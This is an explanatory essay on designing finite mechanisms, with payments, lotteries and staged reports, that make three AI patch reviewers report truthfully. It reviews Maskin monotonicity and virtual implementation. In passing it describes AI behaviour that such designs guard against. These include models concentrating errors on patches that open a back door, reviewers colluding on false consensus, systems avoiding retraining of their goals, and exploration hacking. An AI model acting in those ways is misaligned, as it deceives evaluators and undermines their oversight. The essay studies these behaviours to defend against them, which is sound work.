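# Finite protocols for approximate truthfulness in AI evaluation

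## What would it mean for an AI to be approximately truthful?

An evaluator who cannot check an AI system's reports can still try to set the consequences of each possible report so that the system does best by telling the truth. Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism, and implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies which mechanisms produce the results their designer wants. Computer scientists study a related problem, in which AI systems debate or cross-examine one another before a judge who knows less than they do. In both fields, the best available theorem often guarantees only an approximation, such as the right verdict nearly every time or a report close to the true figure. An evaluator who has one of these guarantees may still lack the other.

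Mathematics offers a large example of the evaluator's position. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also sharing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. About 42 percent of the main results had such a version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended.

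Three in 722 is about 0.4 percent, but that counts only the errors somebody found in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Nobody yet knows which proofs those are. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only one with a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is limited and cannot keep up with sorting good results from bad. That point can hold even if their larger claim, that automated proof is a dead end, is wrong.

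An evaluator has little need for clever incentives when a program can reliably check an answer, even one too long for a person to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could read through. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

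Even then, Lean checks only the formal version it is given. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof of an earlier result, on the equations of fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. A system translating a proof into Lean can pass the check by proving the theorem in some other way, which leaves the written argument unchecked. The mismatch is probably not fatal here. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does capture a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the Lean check still doesn't tell an evaluator whether the paper is right. And for much of what evaluators want to know, such as whether software is safe to install, there may be no complete formal statement to check, leaving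 only a set of reports and the evaluator's power to decide what follows from them.

### Three reviewers and a patch

Suppose three AI reviewers have examined a patch, a proposed change to a piece of software. All three know whether the patch is sound or flawed, but the evaluator does not. This unknown fact is the *state*. Each reviewer sends a *report*, which here is either "sound" or "flawed". The evaluator can accept the patch, send it back for revision or reject it. These are the *outcomes*, and each may come with rewards for the reviewers. The evaluator wants "accept" if the patch is sound and "revise" if it is flawed. Rejection is never the aim, but a designer may find it useful as a threat. A *mechanism* specifies in advance which reports the reviewers may send and which outcome follows from each combination of reports.

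The simplest mechanism is a majority vote, where two or more reports of "sound" from the three reviewers lead to acceptance and anything else leads to revision. Suppose also that the reviewers want what the evaluator wants, only in the sense that they act to bring that outcome about. Telling the truth is then a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the others do. If the other two reviewers agree with each other, the third report changes nothing. If they split, the third report decides the matter, and telling the truth produces the outcome that the third reviewer prefers.

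A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker requirement. It is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Universal truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium of the majority vote, but so is all three reviewers calling a flawed patch sound. If one reviewer switches to "flawed", the evaluator still accepts the patch by two votes to one, so no reviewer has a reason to switch.

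Economists therefore separate *partial implementation*, where at least one equilibrium gives the desired outcome, from *full implementation*, where every equilibrium does. The majority vote achieves only partial implementation. Sensible reviewers with good intentions would probably not join the false consensus, since the truth can never hurt. But if their training has rewarded them for getting patches merged, they may prefer acceptance in both states, and then "sound" is the dominant report.

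A better voting rule would not achieve full implementation in that case. If the reviewers' preferences are the same in both states and the outcome depends only on their reports, they play the same game in both. Every equilibrium for a sound patch is then also an equilibrium for a flawed one, including those that end in acceptance. Something the reviewers care about must therefore differ between the states, and Maskin monotonicity is the precise form of this requirement.

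*Exact implementation* delivers the desired outcome with probability one. *Virtual implementation* delivers it with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε above zero that the evaluator names in advance. With ε at 0.01, the evaluator accepts a sound patch at least 99 times in 100 and may do something else the rest of the time. A mechanism that can't get its failure rate below 1 percent doesn't qualify, because the designer must also be able to reach one in a thousand or one in a million. The reviewers may still be telling the truth every time. The inexactness comes from the evaluator, which deliberately leaves a small part of the outcome to chance to gain some leverage over them.

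Finally, a *finite mechanism* gives each agent finitely many possible messages. The majority vote gives each reviewer two, which makes eight combinations. An infinite mechanism may let dissenting agents each name a whole number and give control of the outcome to whoever names the highest. Since anyone can always name a higher number, the contest never settles, and economists have used such contests to eliminate unwanted equilibria. An AI system with a cap on the length of its output cannot play this game properly, because it can produce only finitely many texts and so there is a largest number it can name.

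### Four things that "approximately" can mean

Virtual implementation limits *per-question error*, the largest probability of a wrong verdict on any single question. If that figure is 2 percent, every patch has at least a 98 percent chance of the right verdict, however unusual it is and whoever wrote it. This is a demanding standard, but it still allows an error to become likely over many attempts. If an attacker can submit the same flawed patch a hundred times, with an independent 2 percent chance of acceptance each time, the chance that it is accepted at least once is about 87 percent.

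*Average error* is the share of questions from a stated distribution that get a wrong verdict. If 99 of every 100 submitted patches are sound, a protocol that accepts every patch regardless of what the reviewers report has an average error of 1 percent. Its per-question error is 100 percent, because it accepts every flawed patch. If attackers learn of the project and the share of flawed patches rises to 30 percent, the average error also rises to 30 percent, even though the protocol hasn't changed. A bound on per-question error also bounds the average error under any distribution, but not vice versa.

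That gap matters more when the system under evaluation can influence where it fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the guarantees it hopes to get from learning theory to promise a success rate of 1 − ε. Standard theory treats the remaining fraction ε, the failures, as randomly distributed over the data. The institute's alignment team points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control the failures strategically. Such a model could keep its error rate within 1 percent while making all of its errors on the patches that open a back door.

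The words "from a stated distribution" are easy to neglect. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Because of that selection, even a perfect measurement of the error rate among the published manuscripts would not give the model's error rate on open problems in general. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed as well.

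*Report error* is the distance between the number a reviewer reports and the true one. Suppose the evaluator counts a patch as flawed when the patched program crashes on more than 1 percent of inputs. If the true rate is 1.1 percent and a reviewer reports 0.9 percent, the report error is only 0.2 percentage points, but the verdict is wrong. An error of 35 points still gives the right verdict if the true rate is 40 percent and the reviewer reports 5 percent. A small report error guarantees the right verdict only when the true rate is further from the threshold than the size of the error.

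*Incentive slack* is the most that an agent can gain by departing from the truth. If a truthful reviewer earns 100 points and the best available lie would earn 100.5, the slack is half a point. Slack measures the temptation to lie, but it doesn't determine what the reviewer will say. A reviewer that ignores such small differences always tells the truth, while one that pursues every fraction of a point always lies. If that lie settles the verdict, the per-question error is 100 percent even though the protocol has almost no slack. Conversely, a reviewer that could gain 40 points by lying may produce no errors until it discovers this. The size of the slack also means little by itself, since doubling every reward doubles the slack without changing the reviewer's choices.

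### Truthful and honest

So far the reviewers have known the state, so a reviewer that reports what it believes also reports what is true. Outside the example, a reviewer can believe something false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. A model that makes a sign error and presents the result in good faith is honest but not truthful. If a model means to deceive but is itself mistaken, it may state a truth by accident, which makes it truthful on that occasion but still dishonest.

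Evans and colleagues argue that regulators should aim for truthfulness, because one can check a statement against the facts without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also see a loophole in requiring only that a system believe what it says. If a falsehood earns a reward, the system has an incentive to come to believe it, which they call "strategic delusion". They regard perfect truthfulness as impossible in practice and propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that contemporary systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

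UK AISI puts honesty first in its research programme. It reasons that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and that people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action is dangerous. However, its alignment team acknowledges that debate, the protocol it has worked on most, currently targets correctness rather than honesty. The team also lists a formal definition of honesty among its open problems.

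The difference between sincerity and accuracy limits how much incentives can reduce error. Suppose each of the three reviewers is honest but mistaken about one patch in ten, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong on 2.8 percent of patches. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10 percent. Rewarding sincerity won't lower either rate, because all three reviewers are already sincere. A better reward might lead them to examine the patch more carefully, but that is different from getting them to reveal what they already know.

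### Why two fields study the problem

Economists came to these questions by studying people with private information and interests of their own, such as bidders in an auction. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, argues for applying the same tools to AI. Present models already flatter and deceive, which the institute takes as arguable evidence of strategic behaviour, and it wants methods that remain sound as capabilities grow. Equilibrium reasoning suits that purpose because it assumes from the start that every agent has found its best reply. A test on today's models, by contrast, may succeed only because they have not yet found a better lie.

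The economic tools need to be adapted for AI. For example, economists know that paying an agent a fixed share of the results is the best contract when the employer cannot list everything the agent might do. UK AISI notes that this result excludes actions that could severely harm the employer, such as sabotage, which a safety argument has to include. Economic models also usually take the agent's goals as given, while developers can change an AI system's goals through training, and a system that knows this may act to avoid being changed. AI systems may also be better than people at colluding, perhaps by showing one another their code. Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from changing strategy alone, so three reviewers could still gain by changing their strategies together.

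Computer scientists study what can be done with limited resources. A best reply may exist but take longer to find than any machine has time for, and a judge can read only so much. Complexity theory, which counts the steps a computation needs, lets them ask what a weak judge can establish about the claims of a much stronger system. Complexity arguments have also led UK AISI to expect that existing debate methods will not converge even to approximate honesty, because a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute.

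The institute wants to combine the two fields to get an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process meets some specification if it gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. It sees this as a middle course between experiments on current models, which may be too weak as evidence about later ones, and full formal verification of a large neural network, which may be too hard. The institute says it is still far from a safety argument of this kind, and obfuscated arguments are only part of the reason. Another is that the theorems describe the equilibria of a game, and training may not reach one. For instance, a model may avoid trying out behaviour that training would have reinforced, a problem known as exploration hacking, and training can then settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

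## Can a finite mechanism secure exact truthfulness?

When three reviewers all call a flawed patch sound, their consensus breaks only if one of them can send a different message that leads to an outcome it prefers. The reviewer must not also prefer that outcome when the patch really is sound, or the mechanism would break true consensuses as well. Eric Maskin turned this requirement into a condition on preferences in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which had circulated as a working paper since 1977. The condition is necessary for any mechanism. It took economists several more decades to show that it is also sufficient for a finite mechanism, provided the designer can use lotteries and payments.

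### Maskin monotonicity

A *social choice function* f assigns to each state the outcome that the evaluator wants in it. Write u_i(x, s) for the value that agent i places on alternative x in state s. The function f is *Maskin monotonic* if, for every ordered pair of states s and t with f(s) ≠ f(t), there are an agent i and an alternative x such that

u_i(x, s) ≤ u_i(f(s), s) and u_i(x, t) > u_i(f(s), t).

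In words, if the state changes and the outcome should change with it, some agent must now prefer an alternative that it did not prefer before. We can read s as the state the agents claim and t as the true one. Agent i can object to the claim, and x is what it gets if it does. The two inequalities mean that agent i doesn't gain by objecting when the claim is true but does gain when the claim is false.

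To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a mechanism implements f in Nash equilibrium. In state s, some combination of messages is an equilibrium and leads to f(s). If the agents send the same messages in state t, they get f(s) again, which is the wrong outcome in t, so the messages can't be an equilibrium there. Some agent must therefore be able to switch to another message and get an outcome x that it prefers to f(s) in t. The agent could have made the same switch in s, but the messages are an equilibrium there, so it doesn't prefer x to f(s) in s. These are the condition's two inequalities. The argument doesn't limit the number of messages, so it also applies to infinite mechanisms.

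### The patch with and without payments

Suppose that each of the three reviewers places these values on the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value if sound | Value if flawed | Extra value if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revise | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Reject | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The evaluator still wants to accept sound patches and send flawed ones back for revision. To expose a false claim that a patch is sound, a whistle-blower would need an alternative worth at most 1 if the patch is sound and more than 1 if it is flawed. No outcome in the table, and no lottery over the three, is worth more than 1, so monotonicity fails. Exact implementation fails too, because if some equilibrium leads to acceptance of a sound patch, the same messages are an equilibrium for a flawed one, where acceptance already gives every reviewer its favourite outcome.

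If the evaluator can make payments, which the reviewers value equally in both states, rejection plus a payment of p is worth p to a reviewer if the patch is sound and 0.5 + p if it is flawed. Acceptance is worth 1 in both states, so for any p above 0.5 and no greater than 1, rejection with the payment is no better than acceptance if the patch is sound and strictly better if it is flawed. At p = 0.75, for example, it is worth 0.75 if the patch is sound and 1.25 if it is flawed. The payment can be much smaller if the whistle-blower triggers only a risk of rejection. A 10 percent chance of rejection, with acceptance otherwise and a payment of 0.075 in either case, is worth 0.975 if the patch is sound and 1.025 if it is flawed.

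This restores monotonicity for one of the two possible lies. Payments don't help with the other, in which the reviewers agree to call a sound patch flawed. The whistle-blower's alternative would have to be worth no more than 0 if the patch is flawed and more than 0.5 if it is sound, a difference of more than 0.5. Payments add the same amount in both states, so the difference has to come from the outcome itself, but the last column of the table never exceeds 0.5. Any equilibrium that sends flawed patches back for revision is therefore also an equilibrium when the patch is sound. Full implementation has to rule out every bad equilibrium, even one that seems odd for reviewers who like acceptance.

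The evaluator can avoid this problem by aiming to reject flawed patches outright, so that revision can be the reward for exposing a false "flawed". A whistle-blower values revision at 0.5 and rejection at 0 if the patch is sound, and the reverse if it is flawed. With payments, the accept-or-reject rule is Maskin monotonic for both lies. The examples below use this rule, with rejection plus 0.75 as the reward for exposing a false "sound" and revision as the reward for exposing a false "flawed".

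### The highest number wins

Maskin also proved a partial converse. With three or more agents, monotonicity is sufficient if f also satisfies *no veto power*, which requires an outcome to be the desired one whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. Without payments, the patch example fails this condition too, since all three reviewers rank acceptance first even when the patch is flawed. With payments, the condition usually holds trivially, because each reviewer wants the money for itself and so no two rank the same outcome first.

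The proof builds a mechanism that works for any such f. As Maskin and Sjostrom describe it in *Implementation Theory* (2002), each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all agents name the same state and the outcome desired in it, that outcome is chosen. If exactly one agent dissents, it gets the outcome it names, but only if, in the state the others name, it would not prefer that outcome to the consensus outcome. In all other cases the agents play an *integer game*, in which whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome.

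A false consensus can't be an equilibrium, because monotonicity guarantees that some agent gains by dissenting. If the messages disagree, all agents, or all but one, can move into the integer game, name a higher number and get their favourite outcome. They will stay where they are only if they already have it, and then the no-veto-power condition makes that outcome a desired one. Maskin and Sjostrom explain that the proof needs three agents because, with only two, you can't tell from conflicting reports which agent is the dissenter.

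When agents' favourites differ, the integer game on its own has no equilibrium, even if agents randomise. However the others randomise, an agent can pick a number high enough to beat them almost every time. A cap on output length changes this for AI reviewers, because it limits how large a number they can write. When all three name the largest possible number, the tie-breaking rule lets one reviewer decide the verdict.

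A *modulo game* is a finite imitation. Each of the three reviewers names 1, 2 or 3, and the remainder when the sum is divided by three determines the winner. Whatever the other two name, each reviewer has exactly one winning number, so there is again no equilibrium in which the reviewers choose definite numbers. But if each picks among the three numbers with equal probability, no reviewer can raise its chance of winning above a third by choosing differently. This is a *mixed-strategy* equilibrium, one in which agents randomise, and it gives control of the outcome to a randomly chosen reviewer.

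Mixed strategies also cause problems elsewhere in Maskin's mechanism when it relies on a modulo game. An agent considering dissent may not know whether the others will agree. Dissenting may win it control in one case and bring it a bad outcome in the other, so it may keep quiet. Maskin and Sjostrom fix this by having each agent submit a plan for what it would choose after each possible consensus. The repaired mechanism uses the integer game again.

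### Jackson's objection

*Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (Jackson, 1992) studies agents that avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that another strategy always matches and sometimes beats. If the designer may use any mechanism, almost any social choice rule can be implemented on this assumption. The proof relies on infinite chains of strategies, each dominated by the next, so agents never reach one they could reasonably settle on. Jackson called such constructions "tail-chasing" and asked what would remain of the theory without them.

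Jackson therefore proposed that mechanisms be *bounded*, which means that every dominated strategy is dominated by some strategy that is not itself dominated. Finite mechanisms are always bounded, because any chain of strategies in them, each dominated by the next, must end. Bounded mechanisms can implement only those social choice functions for which telling the truth is already a dominant strategy when agents simply report their preferences, so almost all of Jackson's original theorem had depended on infinite chains.

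Finite mechanisms lose less under Nash equilibrium, but they still fail in some cases. One of his examples has two agents, two states and four outcomes, a, b, c and d. In both states, agent 1 ranks a first and b second, and is indifferent between c and d. Agent 2 ranks them a, b, d, c in the first state. In the second state it ranks b first and a second, and is indifferent between c and d. The designer wants a in the first state and c in the second. This aim is Maskin monotonic, since agent 2 can expose a false report of either state. Yet no finite mechanism without payments implements it if agents can randomise.

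In the second state, both agents prefer either a or b to the outcome the designer wants. Some messages must still make a possible, because the designer needs it in the first state. The messages against which the other agent can always reach a or b form a smaller finite game, which by Nash's theorem has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. In that equilibrium, a or b occurs with positive probability. Neither agent would switch to a message outside the smaller game, because that would lead only to c or d, the two outcomes both agents like least. The bad equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the full mechanism. An infinite mechanism could avoid this because its smaller game may have no equilibrium.

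One response is to assume more about how agents reason. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, who find tail-chasing mechanisms unappealing, point to a large literature that replaces Nash equilibrium with stricter solution concepts, under which a designer can implement far more social choice rules. Another response is to keep Nash equilibrium and allow the designer to pay the agents.

### Why fines alone are not enough

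*Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) proves that a finite mechanism with lotteries and payments can exactly implement a social choice function in mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium if and only if the function is Maskin monotonic. The theorem assumes finitely many possible states and two or more agents who all know the true state. In every equilibrium, the desired outcome occurs with probability one and nobody pays anything; the payments serve only to deter other combinations of messages.

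Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism that comes close. Each of the three reviewers reports only "sound" or "flawed". A unanimous report leads to acceptance or rejection. If one reviewer dissents, the dissenter gets the whistle-blower's alternative, and the next reviewer in a fixed circle pays a large fine. A two-to-one split can't be an equilibrium in definite reports, because the fined reviewer would escape the fine by copying the dissenter. Any equilibrium in definite reports must therefore be unanimous, and monotonicity eliminates the ones in which all three reviewers lie.

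Reviewers can defeat the mechanism by randomising. With the values above, there is an equilibrium in which each reviewer independently calls a flawed patch "sound" with probability 0.77. Either report then carries a 17.5 percent risk of a fine and has an average payoff, before any fine, of about 0.77, so a reviewer has no reason to change its strategy. In this equilibrium, the evaluator accepts the flawed patch 46 percent of the time.

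All three reviewers are worse off here than if they told the truth. With a fine of 4, each expects about 0.07 instead of 0.5. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* calls a mixed equilibrium "uncompelling" if agents do worse in it than under the designer's intended outcome, and presents a finite mechanism without payments in which any mixed equilibria are of this kind. The mechanism needs a further condition on preferences, and it still requires monotonicity because it implements the desired outcome in ordinary Nash equilibrium. Using it also requires some confidence that agents avoid equilibria that are bad for them, which seems optimistic for separately trained systems, since each adjusts only its own behaviour.

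### The construction of Chen and colleagues

Their full mechanism replaces the integer with a second kind of report. Each reviewer sends a *self-report*, which states the reviewer's own preferences, and a *group report*, which lists the preferences of all three. In the patch example, a reviewer's preferences are those of either the sound state or the flawed state. There are two possible self-reports and eight possible group reports, so each reviewer has 16 possible messages, which makes 4,096 combinations across the three reviewers. Only two of the eight group reports describe a possible state, because all three reviewers have the same preferences in each state.

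The designer first prepares a list of challenges, which gives an alternative for each state a group report might claim and each preference a self-report might state. If the group report claims "sound" and another reviewer's self-report is "flawed", the alternative is rejection plus 0.75 for that reviewer. If the claim is "flawed" and the self-report is "sound", the alternative is revision. When the two agree, the alternative is the desired outcome, and there is no challenge. Chen and colleagues prove that the designer can always choose the list so that a truthful self-report is at least as good as a false one, whatever state the others claim.

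"At least as good" still allows a reviewer to lie when lying is equally good, so the designer also needs a small device that makes truth strictly better. Chen and colleagues take it from Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, who had used it for virtual implementation. The designer prepares what they call *dictator lotteries* for each reviewer, one for each possible self-report. The reviewer strictly prefers the lottery meant for its true preferences. In the patch example, a self-report of "sound" can select revision and a self-report of "flawed" can select rejection, each with a fine of 2 for every reviewer. The fine makes both worse than any ordinary outcome but doesn't change which of the two a reviewer prefers.

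The evaluator now draws two reviewers at random, in order, and checks the first one's group report against the second's messages. If their group reports match and describe a possible state, and the second reviewer's self-report doesn't challenge this, the evaluator chooses the desired outcome for that state. If the first reviewer's group report describes no possible state, the evaluator uses the two reviewers' dictator lotteries, each with probability one half. In the remaining cases, where the group reports conflict or there is a challenge, the evaluator uses the dictator lotteries with a small probability ε and the alternative on the list otherwise.

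When ε is 0.01, exposing a false "sound" is worth 1.22 to the challenger, accepting is worth 1, and challenging a true "sound" is worth about 0.73. Here ε is the probability of a lottery that no equilibrium triggers, so unlike the ε in virtual implementation, it adds nothing to the error.

Finally, payments tie the group reports to the self-reports. Suppose the group reports of reviewers 1 and 2 disagree about reviewer 2's preferences. If reviewer 1's version matches reviewer 2's self-report, reviewer 2 pays reviewer 1 a sum, such as 4 here, that is larger than anything at stake in the outcome. Otherwise, both pay that sum to the evaluator. A reviewer's self-report never affects its own payments, so the reviewer has no financial reason to distort it.

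In the earlier example, three reviewers call a flawed patch sound in all their reports. If reviewer 2 changes its self-report to "flawed", it has a one-in-three chance of being the reviewer whose challenge counts, and its expected value rises from 1 to about 1.07. Reviewers 1 and 3 can then each gain 4 by correcting the entries about reviewer 2 in their group reports. Once they do, reviewer 2 loses money until it corrects its own group report. Chen and colleagues call this the "contagion of truth".

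The theorem covers every equilibrium, including mixed ones, so proving it takes more than this chain of adjustments. The proof starts from the fact that a false self-report can occur in equilibrium only if it never affects the outcome, because the dictator lotteries make the truth strictly better whenever there is some chance that it will. If all self-reports are truthful, contagion makes all group reports truthful too. If a reviewer sometimes sends a false self-report, then each time it does, its group report must match everyone else's. If it sent a different group report at other times, the conflict would let the others' self-reports affect the outcome, so those self-reports would be truthful, and the payments would lead the reviewer back to the common group report. So in every equilibrium, all group reports agree on a single state.

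It remains to show that nobody challenges the agreed state. Suppose somebody does. Then self-reports matter, so they are all truthful, and contagion makes the agreed state the true one. This is a contradiction, because the list contains no challenge by an agent with true preferences against a true state. An unchallenged state must lead to the right outcome, because otherwise monotonicity would give some agent a profitable challenge. In the patch example, the only equilibrium is therefore for all three reviewers to report truthfully. In general, the theorem guarantees only the outcome, and agents may agree on a false state if the evaluator wants the same outcome in both that state and the true one.

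In earlier slides with the same title, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2018) had each agent make three reports: one to select its dictator lottery, one about everybody's preferences and one to decide whether to challenge. The published mechanism uses the self-report both to select the lottery and to decide whether to challenge, which works only because the list of challenges never rewards a false self-report.

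### Finiteness or preferences

Without payments, the patch example fails solely because every reviewer likes acceptance best in both states, which no number of extra messages can change. In Jackson's example the aim is monotonic, and the only obstacle is that a finite mechanism is guaranteed to have a mixed equilibrium. Payments remove that obstacle too. Chen and colleagues note that arbitrarily small payments are enough in his example, and prove the same for three or more agents whenever the aim is monotonic without payments. The patch example falls outside that result because its aim is monotonic only with payments.

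A finite mechanism limits the designer when there are infinitely many states. If the reviewers know a patch's exact crash rate and the evaluator wants a different outcome for each possible rate, finitely many messages can't produce them all. In a longer version of the paper, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021) extend the theorem to such cases, provided that preferences and desired outcomes vary continuously with the state. The mechanism is then infinite, but every agent still has a best reply to whatever the others do, unlike in an integer game.

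With finitely many states, then, exact truthfulness depends mostly on what the evaluator can assume about the reviewers. They must know the state, and they must care about payments in a way that doesn't depend on it. The theorem also assumes that they randomise independently. If they can coordinate through a shared signal, the relevant concept is correlated equilibrium, which needs its own theorem. Evidence that exists in only one of the states would also help, since it distinguishes the states even where preferences don't.

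Even with payments, a finite mechanism can't exactly implement the aim of an evaluator that wants flawed patches revised, not rejected, but it can come very close. Suppose the evaluator instead aims to revise a flawed patch with probability 0.99 and reject it with probability 0.01. The mechanism can then offer certain revision to a reviewer who wants to expose a false report of "flawed". To the reviewer, certain revision is worth 0.5 if the patch is sound, compared with 0.495 for the 0.99/0.01 mix, and 0 if it is flawed, compared with 0.005. This is enough for monotonicity, so a finite mechanism with payments can implement the altered aim exactly. The same holds for any smaller positive chance of rejection, but the reviewer's gain from exposing a false report is always half that chance, so it shrinks too.

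## How does virtual implementation work?

A small chance of rejecting flawed patches gives the reviewers a reason to expose a false report of "flawed", but exposing a false report of "sound" still requires a payment. The evaluator needs no payments if it adds a small chance of every outcome to both verdicts.

Suppose it accepts a patch that the reviewers call sound with probability 0.98, and revises or rejects it with probability 0.01 each. If they call the patch flawed, it chooses revision with probability 0.98 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 0.01. A reviewer who objects to "sound" can move the 1 percent chance of revision to rejection. A reviewer who objects to "flawed" can move the 1 percent chance of rejection to revision. With the same values as before, the four lotteries are worth this much to each reviewer:

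| Lottery | Value if sound | Value if flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of "sound": 98% accept, 1% revise, 1% reject | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Objection: 98% accept, 2% reject | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claim of "flawed": 98% revise, 1% accept, 1% reject | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Objection: 99% revise, 1% accept | 0.505 | 0.01 |

The reviewer gains 0.005 from either objection if the claim is false and loses 0.005 if it is true. The altered aim is therefore Maskin monotonic without payments.

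Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988 and Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, found that this works for almost any aim. Their theorem needs three or more agents who judge lotteries by their average value, none of whom is indifferent among all the outcomes. To see why it holds, let d(a) be a change in the probability of each outcome a, with all the changes adding up to zero. Agent i can expose a false claim of state s when the true state is t if some change satisfies

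Σ d(a)·u_i(a, s) ≤ 0 and Σ d(a)·u_i(a, t) > 0.

Such a change exists whenever the agent ranks lotteries differently in the two states, but the evaluator can't always make it. If the evaluator has promised acceptance with certainty, it can only lower the probability of acceptance, which every reviewer dislikes in both states. If every outcome already has some probability, the evaluator can raise or lower any of those probabilities, so it can make any change that is small enough. The no-veto-power condition then holds automatically, as Maskin and Sjostrom point out, because none of these lotteries is any agent's favourite. An agent would always prefer a little more weight on their best outcome.

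As in exact implementation, the agents' preferences must differ between the states. The reviewers like acceptance best in both states, but whether they prefer revision or rejection depends on whether the patch is sound. The evaluator uses this preference to learn whether it should accept the patch. With only two agents, some aims cannot be implemented even virtually, and Sen and Abreu give a condition that identifies them.

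### One report for a lottery, 400 for the verdict

The shortest proof of this theorem applies Maskin's mechanism, including its integer game, to the altered aim. Maskin and Sjostrom say that the original papers used better-behaved mechanisms. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) went further, using only finite mechanisms and allowing mixed strategies. They proved that with three or more agents, finitely many possible combinations of preferences and very weak restrictions on those preferences, a designer can virtually implement any social choice function. Jain and Lombardi (2018) later modified the mechanism for designers who would accept any of several outcomes in a given state.

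The mechanism divides the decision into many small pieces and fines whoever is first to depart from the truth. Here is a version for the three reviewers, with ε at 0.02. The aim is still to accept sound patches and revise flawed ones, which could not be implemented exactly in Nash equilibrium.

Each of the three reviewers submits 401 reports at once, each either "sound" or "flawed". With probability 0.02, the evaluator picks one reviewer at random and acts on its first report alone, choosing revision for "sound" and rejection for "flawed". With probability 0.98, it ignores the first reports, draws a number from 1 to 400 and uses the three later reports with that number. It accepts the patch if most of them are "sound" and chooses revision otherwise. Each set of three reports therefore has only a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the main verdict.

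The first reports also set a standard, which is the word that the majority of them contain. The evaluator compares all the later reports with this standard, in order, and finds the earliest step at which any reviewer departs from it. Every reviewer who departs at that step pays a fine of 0.003. For each later report that differs from the standard, the reviewer also pays a fine of half a millionth, which serves only to break ties. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' exact mechanism used payments of 4 in the version of the example that it could handle.

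### Deleting the lies

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy does better whatever the other reviewers do. A reviewer has no reason to use such a strategy. If all the reviewers know this about one another, each can rule out the others' dominated strategies, and more of its own strategies may then be dominated in the smaller game that remains. Economists call repeating this process *iterated dominance*.

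The first round deletes every strategy with a false first report. The lottery occurs with probability 0.02 and depends on a given reviewer with probability one third. The difference between revision and rejection is worth 0.5, so a false first report lowers the reviewer's expected payoff by 0.02 × 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.0033. It might reduce the reviewer's fines by changing the standard, but the fines never total more than 0.0032. A true first report is therefore better, whatever the other reports are.

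The standard is now the truth, and the second round deletes every strategy that contains a lie at step 1. A lie there can change the majority only if the other two reviewers disagree, which means one of them is also lying at step 1. If the patch is flawed, the lie then raises the chance of acceptance by 0.98/400, which is worth 0.00245 to the reviewer. But the reviewer also loses 0.003 to a fine that would fall only on the other liar if the reviewer told the truth at step 1. If the other two agree, the lie doesn't change the outcome, and the reviewer loses at least half a millionth.

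Once nobody lies at step 1, step 2 is the earliest step at which anyone can depart from the standard, so the same argument rules out lying there. After 401 rounds of deletion, only truth-telling remains. The evaluator then accepts a sound patch with probability 0.98 and revises it with probability 0.02. It revises a flawed patch with probability 0.98 and rejects it with probability 0.02. The error on each question is 2 percent, but in this example the evaluator never accepts a flawed patch and nobody pays a fine.

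The mechanism needs many steps because, with only one later report and the same fine, two reviewers could call a flawed patch sound while the third told the truth. Either liar would lose 0.98 by changing its report and save only about 0.003, so neither would change it. With 400 steps, a liar gives up only a four-hundredth of its gain by telling the truth at one more step. If reviewers 1 and 2 both plan to lie from step 1 onwards, reviewer 1 does better by waiting until step 2 and letting reviewer 2 incur the fine. Reviewer 2 then does better by waiting until step 3. They continue until neither lies at all, and each one's payoff has fallen from about 0.99 to 0.01.

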